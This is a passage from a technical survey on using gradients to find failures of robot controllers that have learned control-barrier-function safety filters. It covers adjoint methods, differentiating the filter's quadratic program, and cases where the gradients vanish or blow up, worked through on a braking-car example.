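| 1.0 | 0.20 | 2 | −1.0 | −0.375 |
| 1.5 | −0.55 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 2.0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | – |

The last column adds up to −2, the derivative for a constant push. An early push matters seven times as much as a late one because the speed it adds lasts longer.

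Rerunning the simulation with a slightly different input is a useful check on such derivatives. At 4.1 m/s the margin is −1.0025, a change of −0.2025, which is close to the −0.2 the gradient predicts.

The gradient also gives the next search direction. Starting the car closer or faster would lower the margin, but either change takes the start out of the claimed safe set. Along the edge of the set, where $d = 0.20v^2$, each extra 1 m/s comes with 1.6 m of extra distance. Together these change the margin by $1.6 - 2 = -0.4$ m, so the search moves towards faster and more distant starts.

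### Pontryagin's principle and the worst disturbance

The recursion is a discrete version of an equation from optimal control, the study of how to choose inputs that make some quantity as large or small as possible. Suppose the simulator takes small steps of length $\Delta$, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta\,\varphi(x_t, w_t)$, where $\varphi$ is the rate of change of the state with the policy and filter included. Then $A_t = I + \Delta\,\partial\varphi/\partial x$. At steps where $p_t = 0$, the recursion becomes

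$$\frac{\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_t}{\Delta} = -\left(\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda_{t+1},$$

and as $\Delta$ shrinks this turns into

$$\dot\lambda = -\left(\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda.$$

This is the costate equation in Pontryagin's maximum principle, and $\lambda$ is the costate. With the exact minimum, the costate starts as $\nabla\ell$ at the closest moment and runs backwards from there.

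The principle states that, at almost every moment, the worst disturbance must minimize the Hamiltonian $H = \lambda^\top \varphi(x, w)$ over the allowed values of $w$. (It is called a "maximum" principle because the usual sign convention is the opposite.) In many models the disturbance is a force that enters linearly, so that $\varphi = a(x) + b(x)w$. Then $H$ is a straight line in $w$ with slope $b^\top\lambda$, and its lowest point over an interval is at one of the ends. The worst bounded disturbance therefore often stays at its bounds, switching from one to the other when the slope changes sign.

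For the car, the slope is the speed derivative in the table. It is negative until the car stops, so the worst push is the largest downhill one throughout. With $w_{\max} = 0.4$ m/s², the stopping distance is $16/3.2 = 5$ m and the margin is −1.8 m.

This suggests a shortcut: set every $w_t$ to the bound that its gradient points towards and simulate again. The gradients may have different signs in the new run, so the search should keep the jump only if the margin falls. If the slope is zero for a while, though, the principle doesn't determine which value is worst. And if the objective includes the probability of the disturbances, $H$ is usually curved in $w$ and the worst value can lie well inside the limits.

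*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) describes an early falsification method that works directly with the costate. It tests systems that have a neural controller but no safety filter. The method simulates a run, finds the moment that determines the run's robustness, and uses half the squared distance between the state at that moment and the nearest violating state as the cost. It then integrates the costate backwards using linear approximations of the closed loop, which common engineering software can supply without access to the equations. Finally, it updates the starting state and the input signal, clips both to their allowed ranges, and raises the step size after a success or lowers it after a failure.

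One of their tests was a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, which had to keep the pressure within a narrow band. Random sampling and simulated annealing (a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate) each failed in all 50 attempts, at 600 simulations per attempt. With gradient steps added, both succeeded in all 50, after an average of 87 and 62 simulations respectively. But gradient search alone, started from three constant inputs, only lowered the robustness from about 0.2 to about 0.0003. The cost function is probably the reason, because the gradient of a squared distance, unlike that of a signed margin, shrinks to zero as the run approaches a violation.

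Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, use the principle to find the edge of the true safe set. They look for runs that touch the limit of what is allowed without crossing it. Such a run must move parallel to the limit at the moment of contact, since otherwise it would cross. They use gradient descent to find states on the limit where this holds, set the costate there to the gradient of the constraint function, and integrate state and costate backwards in time. At each moment they pick the control that maximises the Hamiltonian.

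The car shows why this works. A run that barely avoids the wall ends at $d = 0$ and $v = 0$. Tracing that run back $\tau$ seconds under full braking gives $v = 2\tau$ and $d = \tau^2$, so $d = 0.25v^2$, which is the edge of the true safe set.

Dallas and colleagues used these runs to train a filter on a race car model with eight state variables. With the smaller of two networks and short training, using these runs instead of uniform samples from near the road edge lowered the failure rate from 66% to 30%. With the larger network, the rate fell from 50% to 45%, and the gap narrowed with longer training. They also compared each learned safe set with a reference set, dividing the area the two sets share by the total area they cover. The smaller network's score rose from 0.40 to 0.70 after the short training, but the larger network's rose only from 0.72 to 0.75 after the longest. The reference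 set was also learned, by a network with more training, because nobody can compute the exact set for this car.

To train a filter, Dallas and colleagues optimise the control to keep the car on the road. A falsifier would leave the control to the filter under test and optimise the disturbance to push the car off the road. The backward integration would stay much the same and would be a natural way to generate starting points, but Dallas and colleagues don't try this.

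### Memory and the adjoint method

The backward pass needs every $A_t$, and each depends on the state at its step, so the computer has to store the states from the forward run or recompute them. For the car, these are a few hundred pairs of numbers. Memory becomes a problem when each simulation step runs an iterative solver. According to *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable simulators (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a full recording takes memory proportional to the number of steps times the solver iterations per step times the size of the state. Recording a simulated robot with 60 state variables over 2,000 steps, with 50 iterations per step, would take about 48 MB in double precision. A search that runs a thousand of these rollouts in parallel would need about 48 GB.

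Checkpointing reduces memory use by saving only some of the states. If the program saves every 45th state, the backward pass can simulate one 45-step segment again, differentiate it, discard it and move to the one before. This reduces the memory needed for the thousand rollouts to about 1.1 GB, but the program has to simulate everything twice.

The continuous adjoint method derives the costate equation from the equations of motion and solves it with an ordinary numerical solver. It can also run the state backwards from the end, so that it stores almost nothing. Shu and colleagues point out that the result may not be the gradient of the run that the simulator computed and, separately, that running the state backwards can be unstable. For example, small errors shrink as a well-controlled robot moves, so they grow when the simulation is reversed. A falsifier tries to make the robot crash in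 a particular simulated run, so the gradient of that run, with checkpoints if necessary, is usually the safer choice.

A similar mismatch occurs within each step, because many simulators stop their solver before it has converged but differentiate as if it had. Shu and colleagues tested this on a simulated chain of masses and springs. With very stiff springs and at most ten solver passes, the gradient computed this way was nearly perpendicular to the true gradient of what the program had computed. The mismatch had less effect than this suggests when they used such gradients to fit spring stiffnesses. The two gradients did about equally well from two passes upwards when the target came from the same unconverged solver, but the true gradient did better every time up to four passes when the target came from a converged one.

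*Opt-ODENet* applies the adjoint method to a loop with a filter QP in it. Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Opt-ODENet*, train a neural controller whose output passes through a QP with a barrier constraint. A costate $p$ runs backwards from the end of the run,

$$\dot p = -p\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{F}}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the closed-loop rate of change and $\mathcal{L}$ the running cost. Two more backward equations accumulate the gradients with respect to the controller's weights and the filter's constant $\alpha$. At each moment, the derivative of the QP comes from its optimality conditions. A falsifier would not need the two extra equations, because the value of $p$ at the start of the run is already the gradient with respect to the starting state.

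Miao and colleagues give a formula for the derivative of the filtered action with respect to the state that includes the state's effect through the policy but omits its direct effect on the filter, although their constraint clearly depends on the state. Automatic differentiation of the whole loop would include both terms, so the omission may not affect their code, but anyone who implements the printed equations should add the missing term.

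Their experiment suggests that gradients through a filter carry useful information. A simulated unicycle had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. A controller trained with the filter in the loop had a mean error of 0.20, compared with 0.71 for one trained without the filter and then run with it. Neither hit the obstacle. The barrier function was known in advance, not learned.

### Long runs

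The effect of a small change in the starting state on the final state is given by the product of the matrices $A_t$ for all the steps in between. Over 200 steps, a change that grows by 5% per step is multiplied by $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, while one that shrinks by 5% per step is multiplied by $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.000035. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (2024) likewise attributes vanishing and exploding gradients in a driving simulator to the spectrum of the dynamics, which describes how strongly each direction of change grows or shrinks.

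These gradients can be correct. In the shrinking case, moving the start by a metre moves the end by 0.035 mm, because the controller corrects the difference along the way. The search should then concentrate on late disturbances. The growing case is harder to handle. According to the gradient, moving the start by a millimetre would move the end by 17 m, but long before the end has moved that far, the run will have changed in ways the gradient doesn't describe. The search therefore has to take tiny steps, and the margin may have many local minima.

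*Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) shows this on a simulated four-legged robot, where the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the length of the run. That paper studies training, which needs the average gradient over many random runs. A falsifier follows one run at a time and doesn't have to average, so the variance is less of a problem than the rough landscape that causes it.

Rounding can also make the gradient of a long run inaccurate without any visible explosion. Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient for their chain in single and double precision. The two agreed closely for 40 steps, but the cosine of the angle between them fell to 0.79 at 80 steps and 0.48 at 320 (1 would mean the same direction). The objective differed by at most about two parts in ten thousand, and the size of the gradient did not reveal the error. Almost all of the error came from the forward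 run. When they simulated in double precision and did only the derivative calculations in single, the cosine stayed above 0.999. The same arrangement could be tried in a falsifier that runs on a graphics card, where single precision is common.

Most remedies come from policy training and shorten the path the gradient travels. *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024) multiplies the gradient by a factor slightly below one at every backward step, which suits a drone that only needs to react to nearby obstacles. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) cuts the run into short windows, passes no gradient between them, and trains a second network to estimate the value of the state at the end of each window. In *DiffMimic* (2023), a simulated character trained with the gradient of the full run never learned to jump. *Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time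 optimal control of dynamical systems* (2026) notes that short windows bias the gradient, giving early actions too little credit for late results.

This bias could seriously harm falsification, where an early disturbance may cause a late crash. In the car's braking run, a window over the last second captures only −0.5 of the total gradient of −2 with respect to the push, and none of the gradient with respect to the starting state. A search that can push only during that second lowers the margin to −1.05 m, while one that can push throughout the run lowers it to −1.8 m.

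A value function evaluated at the end of the window can stand in for the rest of the run if it is correct. One second into the run, the car is 0.2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. The correct function $d - 0.25v^2$ equals −0.8 there, which is the margin of the full run, and its derivatives with respect to $d$ and $v$ are 1 and −1, the same as in the table. The learned $h$ has derivatives of 1 and −0.8, so here it would still point the search in roughly the right direction. But using $h$ this way means relying on the function that the search is supposed to test.

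Multiple shooting keeps the whole run but divides it into segments, each with its own starting state. The search can adjust all these states at once, and it penalizes any gap between the end of one segment and the start of the next. With ten segments of 20 steps, the gradient within a segment grows by a factor of at most $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7. The penalties link the segments, so the search can gradually adjust an early segment to suit a later one. Yaghoubi and Fainekos mention 2014 work by Zutshi and colleagues that uses multiple shooting to falsify hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches.

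The segments don't form a real run until the gaps between them close. The tester has to simulate the result again from the first state alone, and any remaining gap then grows over the rest of the run. A gap of 0.1 mm at the first join grows to about 65 cm over the remaining 180 steps. Multiple shooting makes the search easier to guide, but in a system this sensitive, the gaps must still be very small before a candidate counts as a failure.

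### Differentiating filtered rollouts to improve a controller

The closest published match to this backward pass through a filtered loop is *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026), whose purpose is to remove failures rather than find them. A filter can leave a robot stuck when the nominal policy pulls towards the goal, the filter pushes away from an obstacle, and the robot comes to rest where the two cancel. Chen, Mestres and colleagues adjust the policy and the filter's settings to remove such resting points.

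Each training step simulates 512 runs from random starting states with a time step of 0.02 s. The loss combines the robot's squared distance from the goal at the end of the run with the average squared distance during the run. The program differentiates this loss through every simulated step, including the filter. The trained parameters are the gain of a linear nominal policy, the constant $\alpha$ and the weights in the filter's cost. A constrained update keeps the nominal policy stable throughout training. In a test with five elliptical obstacles inside a walled area, the original filtered controller had three resting points that attracted nearby runs. After training, the remaining resting points were all unstable, and every sampled run reached the goal.

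With one constraint and no actuator limits, the filtered action has a simple formula, so Chen and colleagues don't have to differentiate a QP solver. When there are several obstacles, they keep to one constraint by merging the barrier functions with the same log-sum-exp that smooths a minimum over time. This makes the safe set somewhat smaller, which is acceptable when designing a filter. A tester can't make the same substitution, because the merged filter acts differently from the one on the robot, and a crash found with one may not happen with the other.

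To turn their method into a falsifier, one would replace the loss with the margin, differentiate with respect to the starting state and disturbances instead of the controller's parameters, and follow each run separately instead of averaging over 512. Their experiments use a known barrier function and a point in the plane whose velocity the controller sets directly, with no speed limit. The results show that gradients through a filtered rollout can guide an optimiser, but only when the filter never saturates and $h$ is never wrong.

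## Differentiating the filter's quadratic program

The backward pass needs two derivatives of the filter at every step, one with respect to the nominal action and one with respect to the state. Both have explicit formulas when the filter has a single constraint. Let $\dot{x} = f_0(x) + g(x)u$ be the filter's own model of the robot, which may omit disturbances that the simulator's step $f$ includes. The barrier condition is then

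$$a^\top u \ge b, \qquad a = g(x)^\top \nabla h(x), \qquad b = -\alpha h(x) - \nabla h(x)^\top f_0(x).$$

### One constraint

The plane $a^\top u = b$ cuts the space of actions in two. If the nominal action is on the allowed side, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest allowed action lies on the plane, at the foot of the perpendicular from $u_{\text{nom}}$. The perpendicular runs along $a$, so

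$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \mu a, \qquad \mu = \max\left\{0, \; \frac{b - a^\top u_{\text{nom}}}{a^\top a}\right\}.$$

The fraction comes from substituting $u^*$ into $a^\top u^* = b$. Differentiating with respect to the nominal action gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_{\text{nom}}} = \begin{cases} I & \text{if the constraint is inactive,} \\[4pt] I - \dfrac{a a^\top}{a^\top a} & \text{if it is active.} \end{cases}$$

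The second matrix removes the part of a change that lies along $a$ and keeps the rest. Suppose a drone takes velocity commands and has a wall on its right, so that $a$ points left. If the nominal policy commands slightly more speed to the right, an active filter cancels the increase, but it passes on any increase in forward speed in full. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this cancellation "action aliasing", because many unsafe actions lead to the same filtered action.

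Now hold the nominal action fixed and change the state. An inactive filter doesn't respond. For an active one, write $P$ for the matrix $I - aa^\top/(a^\top a)$. Differentiating $u_{\text{nom}} + \mu a$ and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} = \frac{a}{a^\top a}\left(\frac{\partial b}{\partial x} - u^{*\top}\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right) + \mu P\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

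The first term keeps the action on the plane as the plane moves. The second slides the action within the plane, because tilting the plane shifts the foot of the perpendicular. With a single actuator, the action cannot slide, so the second term is zero.

The derivatives of $a$ and $b$ contain second derivatives of $h$, because $a$ and $b$ already contain its gradient. If $g$ is constant,

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} = g^\top \nabla^2 h, \qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial x} = -\alpha \nabla h^\top - f_0^\top \nabla^2 h - \nabla h^\top \frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x}.$$

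Differentiating the calculation of $\nabla h$ in reverse mode gives the product of $\nabla^2 h$ with any vector without building the full matrix. This takes a few times as much computation as a gradient. In PyTorch, the programmer has to set `create_graph=True` when computing $\nabla h$. Otherwise PyTorch treats $\nabla h$ as a constant and gives no warning.

Training usually fits $h$ and perhaps its gradient, so the second derivatives of a learned $h$ may be far from those of the true function. This does not harm the search, because the search needs the derivatives of the filter itself, and the filter uses the learned $h$, including its errors.

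### The car in three regimes

For the car with $h = d - 0.20v^2$, the gradient of $h$ is $(1, -0.4v)$, so $a = -0.4v$ and $b = v - \alpha h$. The nominal policy holds the car's speed constant ($u_{\text{nom}} = 0$). With $\alpha = 1$, the filter has three regimes, shown here at 3 m/s.

| Regime | Condition | Distance (m) | Filtered acceleration (m/s²) | Derivative by nominal action | Derivative by distance | Derivative by speed |
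|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inactive | $h \ge v$ | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter active | $0.2v \le h < v$ | 3.8 | −0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | −1.56 |
| Brakes saturated | $h < 0.2v$ | 2.35 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row $a = -1.2$ and $b = 1$, so the action is $1/(-1.2) = -0.83$. An extra metre per second raises $b$ by 2.2 and lowers $a$ by 0.4, so the derivative by speed is

$$\frac{2.2 - (-0.83)(-0.4)}{-1.2} = -1.56.$$

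The change of −0.4 in $a$ is the second derivative of $h$. A program that treats $\nabla h$ as constant leaves out this change and gets −1.83, which is 18% too large.

A car that approaches the wall at 10 m/s passes through all three regimes. The filter starts to brake 30 m from the wall. Numerical integration shows that the brakes saturate 1.9 seconds later, at about 7.5 m/s and 12.8 m from the wall. The car needs 14.2 m to stop, so the margin is about −1.3 m.

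At the moment of saturation, the derivatives of the margin are 1 for distance and about −3.8 for speed. Propagating them back through the active phase to the 30 m mark gives 0 for distance and about −0.6 for speed. The distance derivative is 0 because a car that starts farther back cruises for longer and then repeats the same motion. Only the cruising speed affects the margin, and a search that follows the gradient correctly raises that speed.

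A program that left out $\partial F/\partial x$ would instead compute derivatives of 1 for distance and −5.7 for speed at the 30 m mark. The search would then needlessly move the start closer to the wall, and it would overestimate by a factor of more than nine how much a higher speed lowers the margin.

### Several constraints

Most filters have more than one constraint. Each actuator limit is a linear constraint (the car's brake limit is $u \ge -2$), and a robot may have a barrier function for every obstacle. Write the constraints as $a_i^\top u \ge b_i$. Which of them are active depends on the state, so there is no single formula for the action. But the action must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which characterise the solution of any QP of this kind:

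$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \sum_i \mu_i a_i, \qquad a_i^\top u^* \ge b_i, \qquad \mu_i \ge 0, \qquad \mu_i\,(a_i^\top u^* - b_i) = 0.$$

The multiplier $\mu_i$ measures how hard constraint $i$ pushes the action away from the nominal one. By the last equation, a constraint can push only if it is active.

To differentiate the solution, one differentiates these equations. For constraint $i$ the last one gives

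$$\mu_i\,(a_i^\top du^* + da_i^\top u^* - db_i) + (a_i^\top u^* - b_i)\,d\mu_i = 0.$$

If the constraint is inactive, $\mu_i$ is zero and the second bracket is positive, so $d\mu_i = 0$ and the constraint drops out. If it is active and $\mu_i$ is positive, the first bracket must be zero, which keeps the action on that constraint. Let $C$ be the matrix whose rows are the active $a_i^\top$, and let $b$ and $\mu$ now be the vectors of their right-hand sides and multipliers. Then

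$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -C^\top \\ C & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} du^* \\ d\mu \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} du_{\text{nom}} + dC^\top \mu \\ db - dC\,u^* \end{bmatrix}.$$

With one active constraint, solving this system gives the two formulas above. With $k$ independent active constraints and $m$ actuators, small changes in the nominal action affect the filtered action in only $m - k$ directions. If a robot with two velocity commands is in a corner between two walls and both constraints are active, small changes in the nominal action have no effect on the filtered action.

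The system has a unique solution, equal to the true derivative, under three conditions:

- **Strict convexity.** The cost must curve upwards in every direction, so that only one action is best. The squared distance from the nominal action always does. A slack variable with a merely linear penalty does not, because the cost is flat-sided in that variable.
- **Independent active constraints.** No active $a_i$ may be a combination of the others. If two obstacles give the same constraint twice, the solver can split the push between them in many ways, and the multipliers are not unique.
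- **Strict complementarity.** Every active constraint must actually push, so $\mu_i$ must be positive. The car violates this when $h = v$ exactly. The nominal action then lies on the constraint, and the filter is about to start braking but has not yet done so. Both $\mu_i$ and $a_i^\top u^* - b_i$ are zero, so the equation for that constraint reduces to $0 = 0$.

Together these conditions ensure that the same constraints stay active after any small enough change in the state. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) proves that the solution of a strictly convex QP is differentiable for all inputs except a set of measure zero. Rollouts still come close to those inputs, where the gradient can vanish, jump or blow up.

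The KKT conditions don't apply when the car's brakes are saturated, because the QP then has no solution. The zeros in the last row of the table are the derivatives of the fallback rule, full braking.

### Implicit differentiation and unrolling

Solving the KKT system is a form of implicit differentiation, which computes the derivative from the equations that the solution satisfies, regardless of how the solver found it. The alternative, unrolling, records every iteration of the solver and differentiates back through them. It needs memory for all the iterations, and Amos and Kolter note that many solvers for constrained problems include a projection step that may be hard to differentiate. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) add in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* that unrolling has to be tailored to each algorithm and only approximates the derivative of the exact solution.

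That approximation can be an advantage if the robot's solver stops early, because the implicit derivative then has the mismatch that Shu and colleagues measured on their chain of springs. A filter QP is usually small enough to solve almost exactly, so implicit differentiation is the natural choice. But if the robot's computer can run only a few solver iterations per control step, the tester should simulate those iterations and unroll them.

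At each step, the backward pass computes the vector of derivatives of the margin with respect to the filtered action. Solving the transposed KKT system once with this vector gives the margin's derivatives with respect to all the QP's parameters, so the implicit method never has to form the full derivative matrix.

### OptNet and cvxpylayers

The underlying mathematics comes from 1960s sensitivity analysis. Amos and Kolter turned it into a practical neural network layer that solves a QP on the forward pass and differentiates the KKT conditions on the backward pass. To solve the QP, their solver factorises nearly the same matrix that the backward pass needs, so the backward pass can reuse that factorisation. Factorising takes cubic time in the problem size, while reusing the result takes only quadratic time, so computing the gradient adds almost no time.

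The solver also handles many QPs at once on a GPU. It solved a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints, in 0.18 seconds, while Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 4.7 seconds on a CPU. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at around 1,000 variables. Solving in batches suits a falsifier, since a search with many parallel rollouts has to solve many small QPs at every time step.

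OptNet requires the user to write the problem in one fixed matrix form. Agrawal and colleagues released cvxpylayers, which lets the user write it much as it looks on paper. The software translates the problem into a cone program (a broader class of convex problems that includes QPs), solves it and translates the solution back. It restricts how parameters may enter the problem so that both translations are affine maps, which are easy to differentiate, and it uses implicit differentiation for the solving step. A filter fits these restrictions if the user's code computes $a$ and $b$ outside the layer and passes them in as parameters. Ordinary automatic differentiation then handles the network and its second derivatives.

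Agrawal and colleagues found their layer about as fast as OptNet's on dense QPs and roughly five times as fast on a sparse one, where most matrix entries are zero. If the derivative doesn't exist, the layer returns a least-squares substitute instead of an error. Training can usually tolerate this, but a tester might mistake the substitute for a true gradient.

### Derivatives from an ordinary solver

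Both of these layers limit the choice of solver. *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (Magoon, Yang et al., 2024) removes this limit with a method called dQP. It lets any solver find the action, then checks which constraints hold with equality to within a small tolerance. These constraints form the matrix $C$, and one factorisation of the KKT system gives the derivatives and, if the solver didn't return them, the multipliers. A tester can therefore keep the solver that runs on the robot.

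Of 129 large sparse problems that developers use to stress-test QP solvers, dQP solved all and OptNet solved 38. But Magoon and colleagues ran dQP on each problem with the solver that had done best on it in an earlier benchmark, so much of the advantage comes from the solvers. On a simpler projection problem with 100,000 variables, dQP took about half a second.

*A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (Linghu, Liu and Deng, 2026) also starts from any solver's solution, but its method, dXPP, avoids the KKT system. dXPP replaces the constraints with steep penalties for violating them, smooths the penalties with a softplus and differentiates the resulting unconstrained problem. It evaluates the derivative formula at the solution it already has, without solving the unconstrained problem, and uses penalty coefficients ten times the largest multiplier.

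For a filter with one active constraint, dXPP gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_{\text{nom}}} \approx I - \frac{a a^\top}{a^\top a + 1/c}, \qquad c = \frac{10\mu}{4\delta},$$

where $\delta$ sets the width of the smoothing. As $\delta$ shrinks, $1/c$ goes to zero and the exact formula returns. At the default $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the derivative for the car in the middle row of the table is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ instead of 0. Linghu and colleagues prove that their derivative converges to the exact one when the active constraints are independent and strict complementarity holds. In their tests on random QPs, it differed from dQP's by about two parts in ten million at 10 variables and five in ten thousand at 5,000.

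dXPP solves a linear system with one equation per variable and none for the constraints, which makes it faster on large problems. The table gives the times Linghu and colleagues measured for projecting a point onto the set of probability vectors. Each entry shows the backward-pass time and then the total time, in milliseconds.

| Variables | dXPP | dQP | OptNet | cvxpylayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
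| 20 | 0.72 / 5.0 | 0.82 / 5.6 | 0.54 / 5.5 | 1.23 / 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 / 7.7 | 1.5 / 9.2 | 18 / 286 | – |
| 10,000 | 1.5 / 46 | 10 / 57 | 2,647 / 34,122 | – |
| 1,000,000 | 226 / 5,212 | 951 / 6,103 | – | – |

At a million variables, dXPP's backward pass was four times as fast as dQP's, but its total time was only 15% lower because solving the QP took most of the time. The difference was much larger in a portfolio problem where many constraints were active and strict complementarity often failed. With the longest planning horizon, dXPP's backward pass took 0.11 seconds, OptNet's 0.61 and dQP's 39.

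These comparisons are weak evidence about safety filters, whose QPs typically have one variable per actuator. A seven-joint robot arm has a smaller QP than any in the table. At 20 variables, OptNet had the fastest backward pass and cvxpylayers the lowest total time. Magoon and colleagues also note that dQP doesn't yet run on graphics cards. For a falsifier, solving thousands of tiny QPs in parallel probably matters more than solving one huge one. With a single constraint, the closed-form formula should be faster than all four.

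### Training policies through the filter

People have mostly used differentiable filters to train policies. If a designer trains a policy alone and adds the filter afterwards, the policy never learns to allow for the corrections. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared this with training through the filter. In one test, a car had to follow another at a safe distance, with $h$ equal to the gap minus 1.8 times the speed. Adding the filter after training gave an average cost of 818 over five starting states, while training through it gave 258. In a second test, with two aircraft on crossing paths, the costs were 2,558 and 1,901 respectively. Both filtered versions stayed safe in both tests.

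The better policies took far longer to train. One pass of training for the car took 11 seconds through the filter, which used cvxpylayers, and 0.03 seconds without it. For the aircraft it took 133 seconds instead of 0.24. A falsifier that calls a general-purpose layer at every step could face a similar slowdown. For the car, much of this was probably avoidable: with one actuator, the filter only has to clip the action to an interval, and that needs no QP solver. (This $h$ is also linear, so its second derivatives are zero, which would rarely be true of a neural network.)

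The closed-form Jacobian implies a further difficulty for training through a filter. The policy's weights affect the robot only through the nominal action, and an active filter blocks changes to that action along $a$. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training can get stuck permanently if the whole gradient lies in that direction. They add a small penalty on the squared distance between the nominal and filtered actions. The penalty's gradient lies along the correction and pushes the policy towards actions that the filter would not change. They trained policies this way in differentiable simulations of a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system, and report that filtering did not compromise performance.

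A designer can also treat the filter as part of the environment and train a second network to learn how nominal actions affect the reward. Markgraf and colleagues found that action aliasing is less harmful with this approach than when the gradient passes through the filter. With a suitable penalty, however, training through the filter did as well or better in a range of environments.

A falsifier depends less on the blocked gradient path, because the starting state and the disturbances also affect the action through the state that the filter takes as input. In the middle row of the car's table, the action at that step provides no gradient for training the policy, but the search can still use the action's derivatives with respect to distance and speed.

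## Where the filter's gradient vanishes, jumps or blows up

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but a search for failures depends on the effects of larger changes. A safety filter can respond to those in ways that can't be inferred from its derivative. Its gradient may then be masked, meaning that it is zero or misleading even though a failure exists nearby.

### Directions the filter cancels

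An active constraint cancels any change in the nominal action that lies along $a$. With a single actuator there is no other direction, so the filtered action's derivative with respect to the nominal action is zero.

This zero gradient is usually correct for falsification, because if the policy commands more speed towards the wall, the filter cancels the extra, however large it is. It becomes a problem when the disturbances act only through the policy, such as errors in a camera image that the filter never uses. The search then gets no gradient from the steps in which a single-actuator filter is active, and must rely on earlier steps, where the policy still determines how fast the robot is going when the filter activates.

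### Saturation and infeasible programs

Saturation also makes the action's derivative zero, and it happens just where failures begin. Pushes and changes in the starting state still affect the motion directly, which is why the gradient in the car's full-braking example was correct. Saturation hides only the effect of disturbances that act through the filter's input.

The car with $h = d - 0.20v^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, starting 2.35 m from the wall at 3 m/s, brakes fully at first and never touches the wall. An error in its distance sensor can change this. If the sensor reads too high by $e$ metres during the first half-second and $e$ is below 5 cm, the brakes stay saturated and the run doesn't change, so the derivative of the margin with respect to $e$ is exactly zero. But if $e$ is 0.5 m, the filter brakes at only 1.6 to 1.8 m/s². After half a second (simulated in steps of 0.1 s), the car is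 1.06 m from the wall at 2.15 m/s and needs 1.16 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. The zero gradient at $e = 0$ gives a search that starts there no direction towards this error.

*A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) points out that OptNet and cvxpylayers assume the QP has a solution. A tester who uses such a layer has to add the robot's fallback rule separately and differentiate that rule when the QP has no solution.

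### Borderline constraints

When strict complementarity fails, the action has two different one-sided derivatives. For the car at 3 m/s, this happens 4.8 m from the wall, where $h = v$. The derivative of the action with respect to distance is 0.83 slightly closer to the wall and 0 slightly farther away. The derivative with respect to the nominal action is 0 on one side and 1 on the other.

Software has to return some derivative at such a point. QPLayer, a layer that also handles infeasible programs, treats the borderline constraint as active. The smallest least-squares solution of the KKT system gives a derivative of 0.41 with respect to the nominal action, which is incorrect on either side of the point.

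This rarely does much harm in a rollout. The action is continuous, so a wrong choice affects only the step at which the filter switches on. With 50 steps per second, it changes the derivative of the next speed with respect to the current speed by about 0.04. It matters more when the run stays close to the border for a long time, as when the filtered car creeps up to the wall.

### Where the action barely affects h

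The creeping car also has a derivative that grows without limit. While the filter is active and $\alpha = 1$, the action is

$$u = -2.5 + 2.5\,\frac{h}{v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial h} = \frac{2.5}{v}$$

at a fixed speed. This is 0.625 at 4 m/s and 25 at 0.1 m/s. The number $a = -0.4v$ measures how strongly the action affects the rate of change of $h$. When it is small, the filter needs a large change in action to make up for a small change in $h$. The brake limit bounds the action but not this slope. At 0.1 m/s, the whole range from coasting to full braking corresponds to a change of only 8 cm in $h$.

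For this car, $a$ is zero only at a standstill. A neural $h$ could have other states where $g^\top \nabla h$ is almost zero, and the derivative would blow up there too.

This can make the gradient blow up in the backward pass. At 0.1 m/s and 9.8 cm from the wall, the action's derivative with respect to speed is −25. If the filter updates every 0.1 s, an extra 1 mm/s at one step becomes about −1.5 mm/s at the next. The derivative therefore grows and changes sign from step to step, even though the run is slow and harmless. A real filter with this update rate would jitter for the same reason. The margin of such a run comes from its last steps, so the gradient has to pass through this phase. A tester can clip the gradient, which also distorts the search direction, or end the run once the car is too slow to matter.

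### ReLU barriers

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the kinks, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. If the barrier $h$ is a ReLU network, backpropagation therefore omits the part of the filter's response that comes from changes in $\nabla h$.

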